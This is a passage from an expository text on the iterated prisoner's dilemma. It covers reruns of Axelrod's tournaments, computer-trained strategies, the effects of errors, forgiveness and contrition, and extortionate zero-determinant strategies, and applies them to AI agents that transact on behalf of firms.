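The code for the first tournament is lost, but the programs from the second survive in Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, ran them on modern computers without changing their rules. Axelrod reported using five match lengths but listed only four (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds). The team inferred from the reported average that the fifth was 156 rounds, and ran the tournament 25,000 times.

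Tit-for-tat had the highest average score, 2.88 points per round, and won about 63% of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's program, third in the original, averaged 2.86 and won 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and many programs made some of their moves at random, so another run would have had more than a one-in-three chance of producing a different winner. Most other rankings changed little. The main exception was Danny Champion's program, the original runner-up, which fell to twelfth. The team found and corrected a bug in its code but could not establish whether the bug had affected the 1980 result.

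Borufsen's program usually plays much like tit-for-tat, but it has extra rules for ending mutual defection and cycles of alternating defections. Every 25 rounds, it checks how often its opponent has cooperated and starts defecting if the opponent seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting. This guards against the kind of opponent against which tit-for-tat lost points in the first tournament.

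The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and only about the lowest seventh of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants' knowledge of the first tournament, since many had designed programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to work well with it. The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod had found that a program's scores against five opponents accounted for almost 98% of the variation in overall scores, and in the reruns the same five accounted for almost 96%.

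The team next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the game, and added each possible set of one to four of them, in turn, to the original 63. That made nearly 79 million tournaments.

| Strategies added | Tit-for-tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
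| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

Adding one strategy to the original field made tit-for-tat lose in 32 of 209 cases. Its 85% win rate in these tournaments is higher than the 63% in the reruns, but that doesn't show that newcomers helped it. The tournaments with a newcomer used scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. Tit-for-tat already had the best average in the original field, so it would be expected to win on averaged scores without any newcomers.

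The newcomers won less than 2% of the tournaments, even when there were four of them. Their main effect was to change which of the original programs came first. Knight (2025), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, argues that tit-for-tat's success here is not a sign of strength, because the second tournament happened to suit it particularly well, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake".

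### Errors and a larger field

Knight and colleagues then made two larger changes. They gave every move a small chance of being flipped from cooperation to defection or the reverse. They also combined the original programs with the whole library, for a field of 272 programs.

| Field | Chance of a flipped move | Tit-for-tat's place | Best original program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 63 | None | 1st | Tit-for-tat, 1st |
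| Original 63 | 1% | 28th | Mark Batell's, 1st |
| All 272 | None | 57th | Borufsen's, 16th |
| All 272 | 1% | 70th | Mark Batell's, 5th |
| All 272 | 5% | 69th | Robyn Dawes and Mark Batell's, 3rd |

When just one move in a hundred was flipped, tit-for-tat fell from first place to the middle of the field, because a single accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations. Cooperation among the 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%. The new winner had come 47th in the original tournament and now cooperated 61% of the time, compared with tit-for-tat's 70%. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the people who wrote the programs, since many would have added some protection against errors if the rules had mentioned them.

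Ranking 57th out of 272 in the tournament without errors is still better than almost four fifths of the field. But 11 of the top 15 strategies came from computer training rather than being designed by hand. These strategies cooperated with each other while taking advantage of weaker opponents.

### How the trained strategies came about

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes where these strategies came from. The most successful one is a table with 64 rows. Each row covers one combination of six past moves (the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two, and the strategy's own last two) and gives the next move, cooperate or defect. Others are small neural networks, or machines that move between a few internal states.

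To train a table of this kind, the team started with 40 versions and played each one many times against a large collection of opponents. They kept the ten versions with the highest scores, replaced the rest with altered and recombined copies, and repeated the process for 500 generations. They trained some of the other strategies with a different search method. Whichever method was used, nearly all of the strategies that went on to lead the tournaments were trained to get the highest possible payoff for themselves, so they are a good test for a principal who wants the same thing.

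In a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat did not come first in any of 50,000 repetitions. The best strategies never defected first, even though training did not reward cooperation for its own sake. In a typical tournament, the 64-row table outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents in their individual matches. Always-defect outscored about 162, but its total score was not among the 15 highest.

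The trained strategies part company with Axelrod's advice after the first defection. One of them looks only at the previous round, so its whole behaviour fits in four numbers:

| Previous round | Chance that it cooperates next |
| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 100% |
| It cooperated, the opponent defected | 52% |
| It defected, the opponent cooperated | 0% |
| Both defected | 12% |

If the opponent defects once, this trained strategy keeps cooperating about half the time. Otherwise it retaliates, and if the opponent then goes back to cooperating, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates, earning 5 points a round. Tit-for-tat would have returned to cooperation after one round. The trained strategy cooperates fully with an opponent that never defects.

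However, these strategies had an advantage because Harper and colleagues had trained them on strategies from the same library that supplied most of their opponents. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool. The strategies' lead in the field of 272 may therefore depend on the opponents they faced, as may tit-for-tat's lead in 1980, when many of the entrants had written their programs with tit-for-tat in mind.

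### What winners have in common

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, deliberately varied which strategies competed by drawing 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies. They ran four tournaments with each group: a plain one with a fixed number of rounds, one in which moves were sometimes flipped, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both flipped moves and random endings. Their main results come from the tournaments where the chance of a flipped move and the chance of a match ending after each round were each at most 10%.

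No strategy was the best in all four types of tournament. The strategies that Harper and colleagues had trained took ten of the top 15 places in plain tournaments, seven when moves could go wrong, five when matches ended at random, and one when both applied. That one was a 16-state machine trained with a 5% chance of flipped moves. Unusually, its median position was within the top 5% of the field in every type of tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that strategies trained or designed for errors tend to cope better with new conditions, including those without errors.

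They then looked at what the winners had in common and revised Axelrod's advice. Being nice still helps when moves are free of errors or matches are long. Strategies should retaliate quickly in short matches and be more generous when errors are possible. The advice to avoid envy and cleverness did not hold up in these larger fields, where winners were usually "a little bit envious", meaning they took advantage of some opponents, and complicated rules were no handicap.

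Whether cooperating more helped a strategy depended on the conditions. In plain tournaments, strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher, with a correlation of about 0.3 between cooperation and success. The correlation was about −0.3 with flipped moves, and about −0.6 with both flipped moves and random endings. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average strategy. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this explains tit-for-tat's early success, since a strategy that copies its opponents cooperates about as much as they do.

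Matching the average probably results from good play more than it causes it. A program that cooperated at random in 75% of rounds would have matched the average in Axelrod's second tournament, but its opponents could have defected against it without consequences. Tit-for-tat matches each opponent separately, so opponents don't benefit from defecting against it.

All these rankings come from fixed fields, whereas selection by payoff changes how common each strategy is. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, simulated such selection for every pairing of 164 strategies. The strategies best at taking over a population had been trained to maximise their own total payoff. Those best at resisting a takeover used a "handshake", a sequence of opening moves by which copies of the same strategy recognise each other.

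### Choosing an agent from a ranking

These tournaments count every opponent equally, however common or rare its type is among the parties a principal will actually deal with. A principal who roughly knows that mixture can weight the scores to match it. In the first tournament, for example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger earned the same score against each of the eight nice programs. Tit-for-tat earned 390 points more against Downing's program, and grim trigger earned 157 more against RANDOM. If each of a firm's counterparts resembles one of these programs, tit-for-tat is the better choice unless there are more than about two and a half RANDOMs for every Downing.

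Rank among the top programs may also matter less than it seems. In the reruns of the second tournament, the 15 programs that had originally ranked highest averaged between 2.74 and 2.88 points per round. Submitting the weakest of them instead of tit-for-tat would have lowered an author's score by less than 5%. Almost all of the 15 cooperated more than 80% of the time. For a firm choosing between such agents, a difference in price or reliability could easily outweigh a difference in rank.

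A published ranking can also go out of date because people act on it. Axelrod's second group of entrants had read about tit-for-tat, and their programs changed the field in its favour. If firms all chose the top agent from the same tournament, they would also change the mix of counterparts, and the new mix might favour a different agent. Tournaments between language models have the same limitation, and developers also replace the models every few months.

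A firm that wants to use a tournament as evidence should therefore run its own. The opponents should resemble the counterparts it expects to meet, in roughly the same proportions, and the payoffs, match lengths and error rates should be realistic. Some opponents should be ones that the developers of the competing agents have not trained on, since an agent may score misleadingly well against familiar ones. If the firm can't predict its counterparts at all, the results of Glynatsi and colleagues support choosing an agent that starts by cooperating, retaliates, and has been trained or tested with errors, even if another agent scores slightly higher without errors.

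## What do mistakes and misread moves do to cooperation?

In a long match, two tit-for-tat agents can lose a quarter of their earnings to errors, even if the errors are rare and neither agent ever means to defect. This is why tit-for-tat dropped to the middle of the rankings when Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred. Agents can avoid most of the loss by forgiving some defections or by making amends for their own. Which of these works depends on what went wrong, and a dishonest counterpart can exploit forgiveness.

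### Failed moves and misread moves

Suppose a purchasing agent decides to pay for a shipment, but its call to the bank's payment system fails. The agent meant to cooperate but in effect defected, which is an *execution error*. Both sides can see that no money arrived, so they agree about what happened, even if only one of them knows why.

Now suppose the payment goes through and the seller ships good sensors on time, but the carrier delivers them two days late. The buyer's agent mistakes the late delivery for a breach by the seller. This is a *perception error*, in which one side carries out its move as intended but the other misreads it. The seller's agent has recorded the move as cooperation, while the buyer's agent has recorded it as a defection. If the buyer's agent retaliates, the seller's agent will record an unprovoked defection.

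The difference between a mistake and a misread move depends on what the agents can check. If the payment system wrongly confirms a failed payment, the paying agent has a record of cooperating, and the two agents' records conflict as they do after the late delivery. Game theorists call both kinds of error *noise*.

### How tit-for-tat multiplies an error

In this match, both agents play tit-for-tat and agent A's payment fails in round 2.

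| Round | A's move | B's move | A's score | B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (error) | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

The agents now take turns defecting, with an average payoff of 2.5 a round, and only another error can end the cycle. If that error stops a retaliation, both agents go back to cooperating. If it turns a cooperative move into a defection, both agents defect in every round until another error occurs.

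If errors are rare and equally likely to affect any move, steady cooperation, alternation and steady defection last equally long on average, because any error ends the current pattern. An error turns alternation into steady cooperation half the time and into steady defection the other half, and it always turns either of those into alternation. A long match therefore spends half its rounds in alternation and a quarter in each of the other two patterns. Alternation is split evenly between rounds in which only A defects and rounds in which only B does, so all four outcomes are equally common. Each agent averages (R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) also gives this average.

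Misread moves have the same effect, since tit-for-tat responds to whatever move it recorded. A lower error rate slows the decline but doesn't change the long-run average. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, each agent can expect to earn 2.90 in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.27 in round 200. Two firms that deal weekly for a few months would hardly notice the decline. If agents deal hundreds of times a day, their earnings per round would fall most of the way to the long-run average within the first day.

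### Forgiving some defections

*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it forgives some defections at random by cooperating anyway. It should forgive as often as it can without making defection profitable.

Let g be the probability that it forgives, and suppose δ is close to 1. As with tit-for-tat, a single defection gains the counterpart T − R = 2 and retaliation costs it R − S = 3. But retaliation now comes only with probability 1 − g, so defecting once doesn't pay if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, and g can be at most 1/3. A counterpart that always defects gets 5 whenever the agent forgives and 1 whenever it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4g. That is no better than the 3 from steady cooperation if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions hold if g is no higher than

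min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

A lower δ lowers the limit on forgiveness, because retaliation comes a round after the gain from defecting. The limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, the threshold for tit-for-tat.

After an error, two generous agents retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. With a 1% chance of error per move, each earns about 2.97 a round in a long match, compared with 2.25 for two ordinary tit-for-tat agents. Forgiveness restores cooperation after both mistakes and misread moves because the agents don't have to agree about who defected first.

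### Making amends, or changing course

The agent that made the error can also accept the retaliation without defecting in response. *Contrite tit-for-tat* does this by tracking each player's "standing". A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player using contrite tit-for-tat defects only if it is in good standing and its counterpart is not.

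When agent A's payment fails, A loses its good standing. In the next round, A cooperates and B defects, but B's defection doesn't affect its standing because A provoked it. Then both cooperate again. Each agent scores 5 in one of these two rounds and 0 in the other, only one point less in total than it would have scored without the error.

The same rule fails after a misread move, as Boerlijst and colleagues show by following both players' records. If the buyer's agent misreads a late delivery as a defection, it retaliates. The seller's agent cooperates in that round, which the buyer's agent takes for contrition. But the seller's agent has recorded an unprovoked defection by the buyer, so it defects in the next round while the buyer's agent cooperates. The buyer's agent records a second unprovoked defection, and the two alternate as tit-for-tat agents would. Both have followed the rule correctly,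 but their records disagree about who is at fault, with each blaming the other.

Firms can prevent some of this by giving both agents the same evidence. If both can read the carrier's timestamps, the buyer's agent can see that the seller shipped on time. A shared payment log would let an agent discover that a payment it thought it had made never went through, and that it owes amends.

*Win-stay, lose-shift*, which Boerlijst and colleagues call Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. This amounts to cooperating whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, so the strategy needs no record of standing. If agent A defects by mistake, A defects again because it earned 5, and B switches to defection because it earned 0. Both then earn 1, both switch, and cooperation resumes. A misread move sets off the same steps one round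 later, so the strategy recovers from both kinds of error.

However, the agent that defected scores 5 + 1 = 6 over the two disturbed rounds, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, and the other agent bears the whole loss. An agent could therefore defect on purpose and lose almost nothing. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for stability as T + δP < R + δR, which here becomes 5 + δ < 3 + 3δ. No δ below 1 satisfies it, and at δ = 1 the two sides are equal, so win-stay, lose-shift is borderline at the standard payoffs. If T were 4.5, the strategy would be stable for any δ above 0.75.

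| Strategy | Repairs a failed move | Repairs a misread move | Own average against always-defect | Always-defect's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | No | No | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 3 |

The strategies in the table that can repair a misread move also lose the most to a permanent defector. Contrite tit-for-tat does not keep losing to one, and it did well when Boerlijst and colleagues simulated payoff-based selection. They started 100 populations from always-defect with T = 5.5, and 79 ended up playing contrite tit-for-tat or something close to it. With T = 3.5, 71 did. But these simulations included only execution errors, the kind that contrite tit-for-tat can handle.

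Forgiveness doesn't guarantee that a population will cooperate. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) simulated selection among strategies in a noisy game where players take turns, as many trading partners do. Some populations settled on a cooperative mixture of strategies dominated by one called Forgiver, but others settled on always-defect or grim trigger.

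### How people respond to errors

Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors made people cooperate less with a partner who played tit-for-tat, and recommend generosity as a remedy. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied which strategies people choose for themselves. They had 384 people play the donation game in a lab at Harvard, with a 7/8 chance of another round. In the main conditions, each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Participants learned when their own move had been reversed, but saw only the move that resulted from their partner's choice, not the one their partner intended.

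The benefit b of receiving cooperation was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost c of giving it. Without errors, cooperation would be an equilibrium at all four ratios, since δ was 7/8, which is above c/b in every case. Errors raise the δ that cooperation requires, and with this much noise always-defect is the only equilibrium at the lowest ratio. Participants cooperated least at that ratio, 32% of the time, compared with 49%, 61% and 59% at the three higher ratios. (These figures, like those below, come from the last four matches, after people had gained some experience.)

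Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate at the highest ratio.

| Chance that a move flips | Cooperation overall | Cooperated right after the partner's first defection | Went back to cooperating after retaliating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People overlooked a partner's first defection much more often when it might have been an accident. When one in sixteen moves was an error, they cooperated about as much as people who faced no errors. At twice that rate, cooperation fell substantially. Many participants said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

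The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating. At the three higher ratios, strategies that overlook at least one defection made up an estimated 60% to 63% of the total, while ordinary tit-for-tat made up only 6% to 9%. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even at the ratio where it is an equilibrium. They calculated that against the actual mixture of participants at that ratio, *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have earned 29.7 points per match. The figures for the other strategies were 29.0 for tit-for-tat; 25.4 for win-stay, lose-shift; and 21.0 for always-defect. Tit-for-tat came close to the top partly because matches lasted only about eight rounds, which limited the damage an error could do.

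At the lowest ratio, however, always-defect earned the most. Patience with errors benefits the principal only if enough counterparts are willing to resume cooperation and the gains from cooperating are large enough. The patience did not seem to come from kindness, since people who gave away more money in a separate task were no more likely to overlook a defection. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a successful 2016 replication of the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* by another team.

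### Why faster dealings may not help

Faster dealings raise δ, but Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) show in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that whether this makes cooperation easier to sustain depends on how well the players can observe each other. They compare a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and quicker reports of what happened. All three changes have the same effect if players observe every move perfectly, but not if they see only imperfect signs of each other's moves (*imperfect monitoring*). In that case, a lower interest rate still helps, but a shorter round can contain too little information to show whether the other side cooperated.

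Suppose a supplier's agent sells one sensor a second, and the buyer's agent judges each sensor's quality by whether it fails a test. Honest sensors fail 1% of the time, and shaded ones, where the supplier has skimped on quality, fail 3% of the time. Shading a sensor earns the supplier an extra 2 points. If the buyer's agent suspends trade after every failure, shading raises the chance of a suspension by only 2 percentage points, so the supplier must lose at least 100 points per suspension to be deterred. But an honest supplier is also suspended about once every 100 sensors, so even with the minimum penalty it loses an average of about 1 point per sensor, half of what mutual cooperation adds over mutual defection.

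The buyer's agent can do much better by judging 1,000 parts at once and suspending trade if 20 or more fail. If the supplier has to choose one grade for the whole batch, honest batches reach the limit about 0.3% of the time and shaded ones about 98%. A suspension that lowers the supplier's payoff by about 2,050 points is enough to cancel the 2,000-point gain from shading, and an honest supplier loses less than 0.01 points per part on average. At one part a second, the buyer's agent waits only 17 minutes, which barely reduces δ. If the supplier can choose each part's grade separately, it may shade a few and stay under the limit, so the penalty has to be larger.

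Agents that transact in seconds should therefore not necessarily retaliate in seconds. Their errors can also come in clusters. If a payment system goes down for a minute, an agent that pays once a second will miss 60 payments. A partner playing tit-for-two-tats would start retaliating after two missed payments, and one playing generous tit-for-tat would defect in response to about 40 of them. It makes more sense to count the outage as one incident.

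The signals also need to show who was responsible. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Levine and colleagues (1994) prove that sufficiently patient players can still sustain the usual wide range of outcomes when everyone sees the same imperfect signal. Their main condition is that deviations by different players produce different patterns of signals. Two agents that maintain a shared database may not meet this condition if either could have caused a corrupted entry. Both may then have to be punished for a fault that only one committed.

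### When the counterpart defects on purpose and calls it an error

An agent that forgives genuine errors will also forgive some deliberate defections. Against a counterpart that defects in every round and blames a faulty payment system, generous tit-for-tat earns its principal 0.67 a round, a third of a point less than tit-for-tat. With honest counterparts and a 1% error rate, it earns about 0.72 a round more than tit-for-tat in a long match. Forgiveness therefore earns more on average unless more than about two thirds of counterparts are permanent defectors. In short matches the gain is smaller, because tit-for-tat loses less to errors.

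A counterpart that defects only occasionally is harder to detect. If the agent forgives a third of defections and δ is close to 1, such a counterpart gains roughly nothing from each defection, while the principal loses about 1.7 points. If the agent forgives half of them, the counterpart gains 0.5 points on average and the principal loses 2.

Rules that forgive in a predictable way earn the principal less. A counterpart that defects every other round never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats, so it averages 4 a round and leaves the principal with 1.5. Some participants in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues reported a related trick, which was to cooperate at first and then defect, hoping that their partner would mistake the defections for errors. The estimated share who did this never exceeded 2%, but a developer could easily build the same plan into an agent and run it in every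 match.

Demanding compensation is often easier than judging whether a failure was deliberate. If a counterpart pays 3 points after each failed payment, the principal recovers its loss, and a counterpart that defects deliberately loses more than the 2 points it gained. An honest agent that makes an error in 1% of rounds pays only 0.03 points a round on average. Contrite tit-for-tat has a similar effect without an explicit payment, because after defecting by mistake it lets the other side take 5 points in the next round.

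If compensation isn't possible, the agent can compare the number of errors its counterpart claims with the number it would expect. An honest counterpart with a 1% error rate should make about 10 errors in 1,000 deals, and makes 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. A counterpart that knows how many errors the agent will accept can still pass off a few deliberate defections as errors. If five go undetected, the principal loses 15 points. Two tit-for-tat agents with the same error rate would each lose about 700 points over those 1,000 deals.

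## Can tougher strategies exploit or displace a conditional cooperator?

In a long match, no counterpart can average more than 3 a round against tit-for-tat. A tougher strategy can also keep the tit-for-tat agent's principal below 3, but it can average more than 3 itself only against an agent that gives way. Agents that keep adjusting towards whatever currently earns them the most do give way, and some strategies exploit this. Agents that never retaliate can also replace conditional cooperators in a population by chance, without exploiting them, and the population is then open to defectors.

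### Strategies that tie two payoffs together

Game theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split of the gains from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. They look only at the previous round, so four numbers describe each one. These are the chances that the agent cooperates after both cooperated (p₁), after it cooperated alone (p₂), after it defected alone (p₃) and after both defected (p₄). The designer picks three constants, α, β and γ, and sets

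p₁ = 1 + αR + βR + γ

p₂ = 1 + αS + βT + γ

p₃ = αT + βS + γ

p₄ = αP + βP + γ.

The constants must keep all four chances between 0 and 1. If s is the agent's average payoff in a long match and s′ is its counterpart's, then

αs + βs′ + γ = 0

whatever the counterpart does. Press and Dyson's proof uses a determinant that equals zero, so they call these *zero-determinant strategies*.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof. Over a long match, an agent switches from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back, to within one switch. The values of p₁ and p₂ determine how often it switches to defection, and p₃ and p₄ determine how often it switches back. Setting the two rates equal and collecting the payoffs gives the equation above. The counterpart influences how often each outcome occurs, but it can't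 make the two rates differ, even if it remembers far more of the match than the agent does.

If α is 0, the equation contains only the counterpart's payoff, so the agent can fix that payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with chances 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 holds its counterpart to an average of 2, whether the counterpart always cooperates, always defects or mixes the two. Press and Dyson show that an agent can set its counterpart's average anywhere from 1 to 3 but can't set its own, so it can't use this method to guarantee its principal a fixed payoff.

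### Extortion against a partner that adapts

An *extortion strategy* makes the agent's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of its counterpart's gain. In Press and Dyson's example the multiple is 3, so s − 1 = 3(s′ − 1), where s is the agent's payoff, s′ is its counterpart's, and 1 is the payoff each gets from mutual defection.

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
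| --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| It cooperated, the counterpart defected | 1/2 (50%) |
| It defected, the counterpart cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

The next table shows what happens if the counterpart cooperates at random in a given share of rounds.

| Counterpart's cooperation | Extortioner's average | Counterpart's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
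| 25% | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 3.20 | 1.73 |
| 100% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

In the last row, the extortioner cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and both players get 3 in those rounds. In the other four, the extortioner gets 5 and the counterpart gets 0. The extortioner therefore averages 41/11 per round and the counterpart 21/11.

The counterpart earns more the more it cooperates, so if it adjusts its strategy in small steps towards whatever scores better, it can end up cooperating fully while the extortioner takes three quarters of the gains over mutual defection. Press and Dyson simulated such a counterpart against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plot, and in many others they tried, the counterpart reached its best possible score, 1.59, while the extortioner reached 3.94. They have not proved that this always happens. Raising the factor further gains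 the extortioner little, because its average score can never exceed 4.33 and the counterpart's reward for cooperating shrinks towards zero.

A counterpart that understands the situation can refuse by going back to defection, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both worse off. But refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might change its strategy in response, so it achieves nothing against a player who has fixed her strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch".

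People who play against a program may be in that position. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer players that used either an extortionate or a generous strategy. Extortion earned more when play went on long enough and people knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate players ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have paid.

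An AI agent is even closer to the counterpart in Press and Dyson's simulation if its developer keeps retraining it on its own earnings. Tit-for-tat doesn't adapt in this way. In a long match its average payoff always equals its opponent's, so s − 1 = 3(s′ − 1) can hold only if both averages are 1. Because tit-for-tat doesn't concede, its principal gets 0.91 less a round, but the extortioner gets no more than it would from mutual defection.

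### What extortion earns from everyone else

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) studies zero-determinant strategies that do the opposite. These *generous* strategies fix the ratio between the two players' shortfalls from the mutual-cooperation payoff, and the generous player takes the larger shortfall. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one example always cooperates after its counterpart has cooperated, with probability 1/8 after cooperating alone, and with probability 1/4 after both defected. The counterpart's payoff always ends up half as far below 3 as the generous player's. Here is how the factor-3 extortioner does against this strategy and several others.

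| Extortioner's counterpart | Extortioner's average | Counterpart's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always-defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Another extortioner | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The extortioner could have earned 3 by cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift, the generous strategy or tit-for-tat. It earns more than 3 only against always-cooperate, where plain defection would have earned 5. Extortion is therefore useful mainly against counterparts that learn, since they respond to plain defection by defecting too.

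Even then, an extortioner does better than a tit-for-tat agent only if most counterparts are learners. Suppose some counterparts are learners that adapt until they cooperate fully, and the rest play tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat agent earns 3 a round against either kind. An extortioner earns 0.73 more a round against each learner but 2 less against each tit-for-tat player, so it comes out ahead only if more than 73% of counterparts are learners. Zero-determinant strategies typically did badly in the tournaments that Glynatsi and colleagues ran.

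Under payoff-based selection, extortioners meet each other more often as they spread, and they earn only 1 a round from each other. A lone generous agent among extortioners earns 1.40 a round. A lone extortioner among generous agents earns 2.20, while the generous agents earn 3 from each other. At these payoffs, the generous strategy earns more than extortion at any mixture of the two if the population has at least five members. Hilbe and colleagues find that extortioners maintain their share only in populations of about ten or fewer.

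Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that started with extortion strategies, and on average the populations moved to generous ones. When they allowed every strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. The generosity of those strategies is limited. In a large population playing the donation game, the generous player's shortfall can be at most about twice its counterpart's.

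Extortion does better when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners on one side never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated animals and the microbes that live inside them. When the microbes adapted faster, their hosts came to play extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus. Similarly, a large buyer that keeps its agent's strategy fixed might gain at the expense of suppliers that retrain theirs every week. But once the suppliers cooperate, the buyer would be tempted to defect in every round, and if it did, they would learn to stop cooperating.

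Recognition can also protect extortioners from each other. According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), zero-determinant strategies are not generally evolutionarily stable, but they can be if they recognise each other. AI agents built on the same model might be able to do so, as copies of some computer-trained strategies do through their opening moves.

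### Partners, rivals and strategies that are both

The generous strategies are partners because they cooperate fully with each other and a counterpart can do no better than cooperate with them. Only partners can sustain full cooperation. The extortion strategies, which never earn a lower average payoff than their counterparts, are rivals.

Wang and Lin (2017), in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give a quick test for rivals that look only at the previous round. The strategy must never cooperate after mutual defection (p₄ = 0), and p₂ + p₃ must be at most 1. The factor-3 extortioner passes with a sum of 0.77, and tit-for-tat with exactly 1. The four-number strategy that Harper and colleagues trained by computer fails because it cooperates 12% of the time after mutual defection.

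Without errors, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival in a very long match, where the one round it can lose has no effect on the average payoff. In a shorter match that round does affect the average, and no strategy can be both, because a partner has to cooperate in the first round and this exposes it to a loss that a rival must avoid.

Errors make the combination much harder even in a very long match. Two tit-for-tat agents then average only 2.25, so tit-for-tat is no longer a partner. Generous tit-for-tat is still a partner but falls behind a permanent defector. To be a partner without falling behind, an agent has to forgive mistaken defections and punish deliberate ones without being able to tell them apart. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to find every strategy that does this, among those that make no random choices and remember at most three rounds.

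| Rounds remembered | Possible strategies | Both partner and rival despite errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | About 18 billion billion | About 7 trillion |

The 7 trillion make up only about one in 2.6 million of the strategies that remember three rounds. Murase and Baek single out one that they call CAPRI, because five rules describe it:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
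- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish a counterpart's defection once.
- Go back to cooperation if either side cooperates during mutual defection.
- Defect in all other cases.

When two CAPRI agents meet and one agent's payment fails, the other defects once while the first cooperates, and then both cooperate again. A counterpart that defects on purpose gets the same response. If it cooperates while CAPRI punishes it, it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so it loses a point. If it keeps defecting, CAPRI defects too.

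Murase and Baek's guarantee assumes that errors are very rare, that future payoffs count as much as present ones, and that both agents have the same record of the match. Misread moves violate the last assumption. If a buyer's agent misreads one late delivery as a defection, CAPRI's rules lead to mutual defection four rounds later. Both agents then keep defecting until one cooperates by mistake.

### When the counterpart's gain costs the principal money

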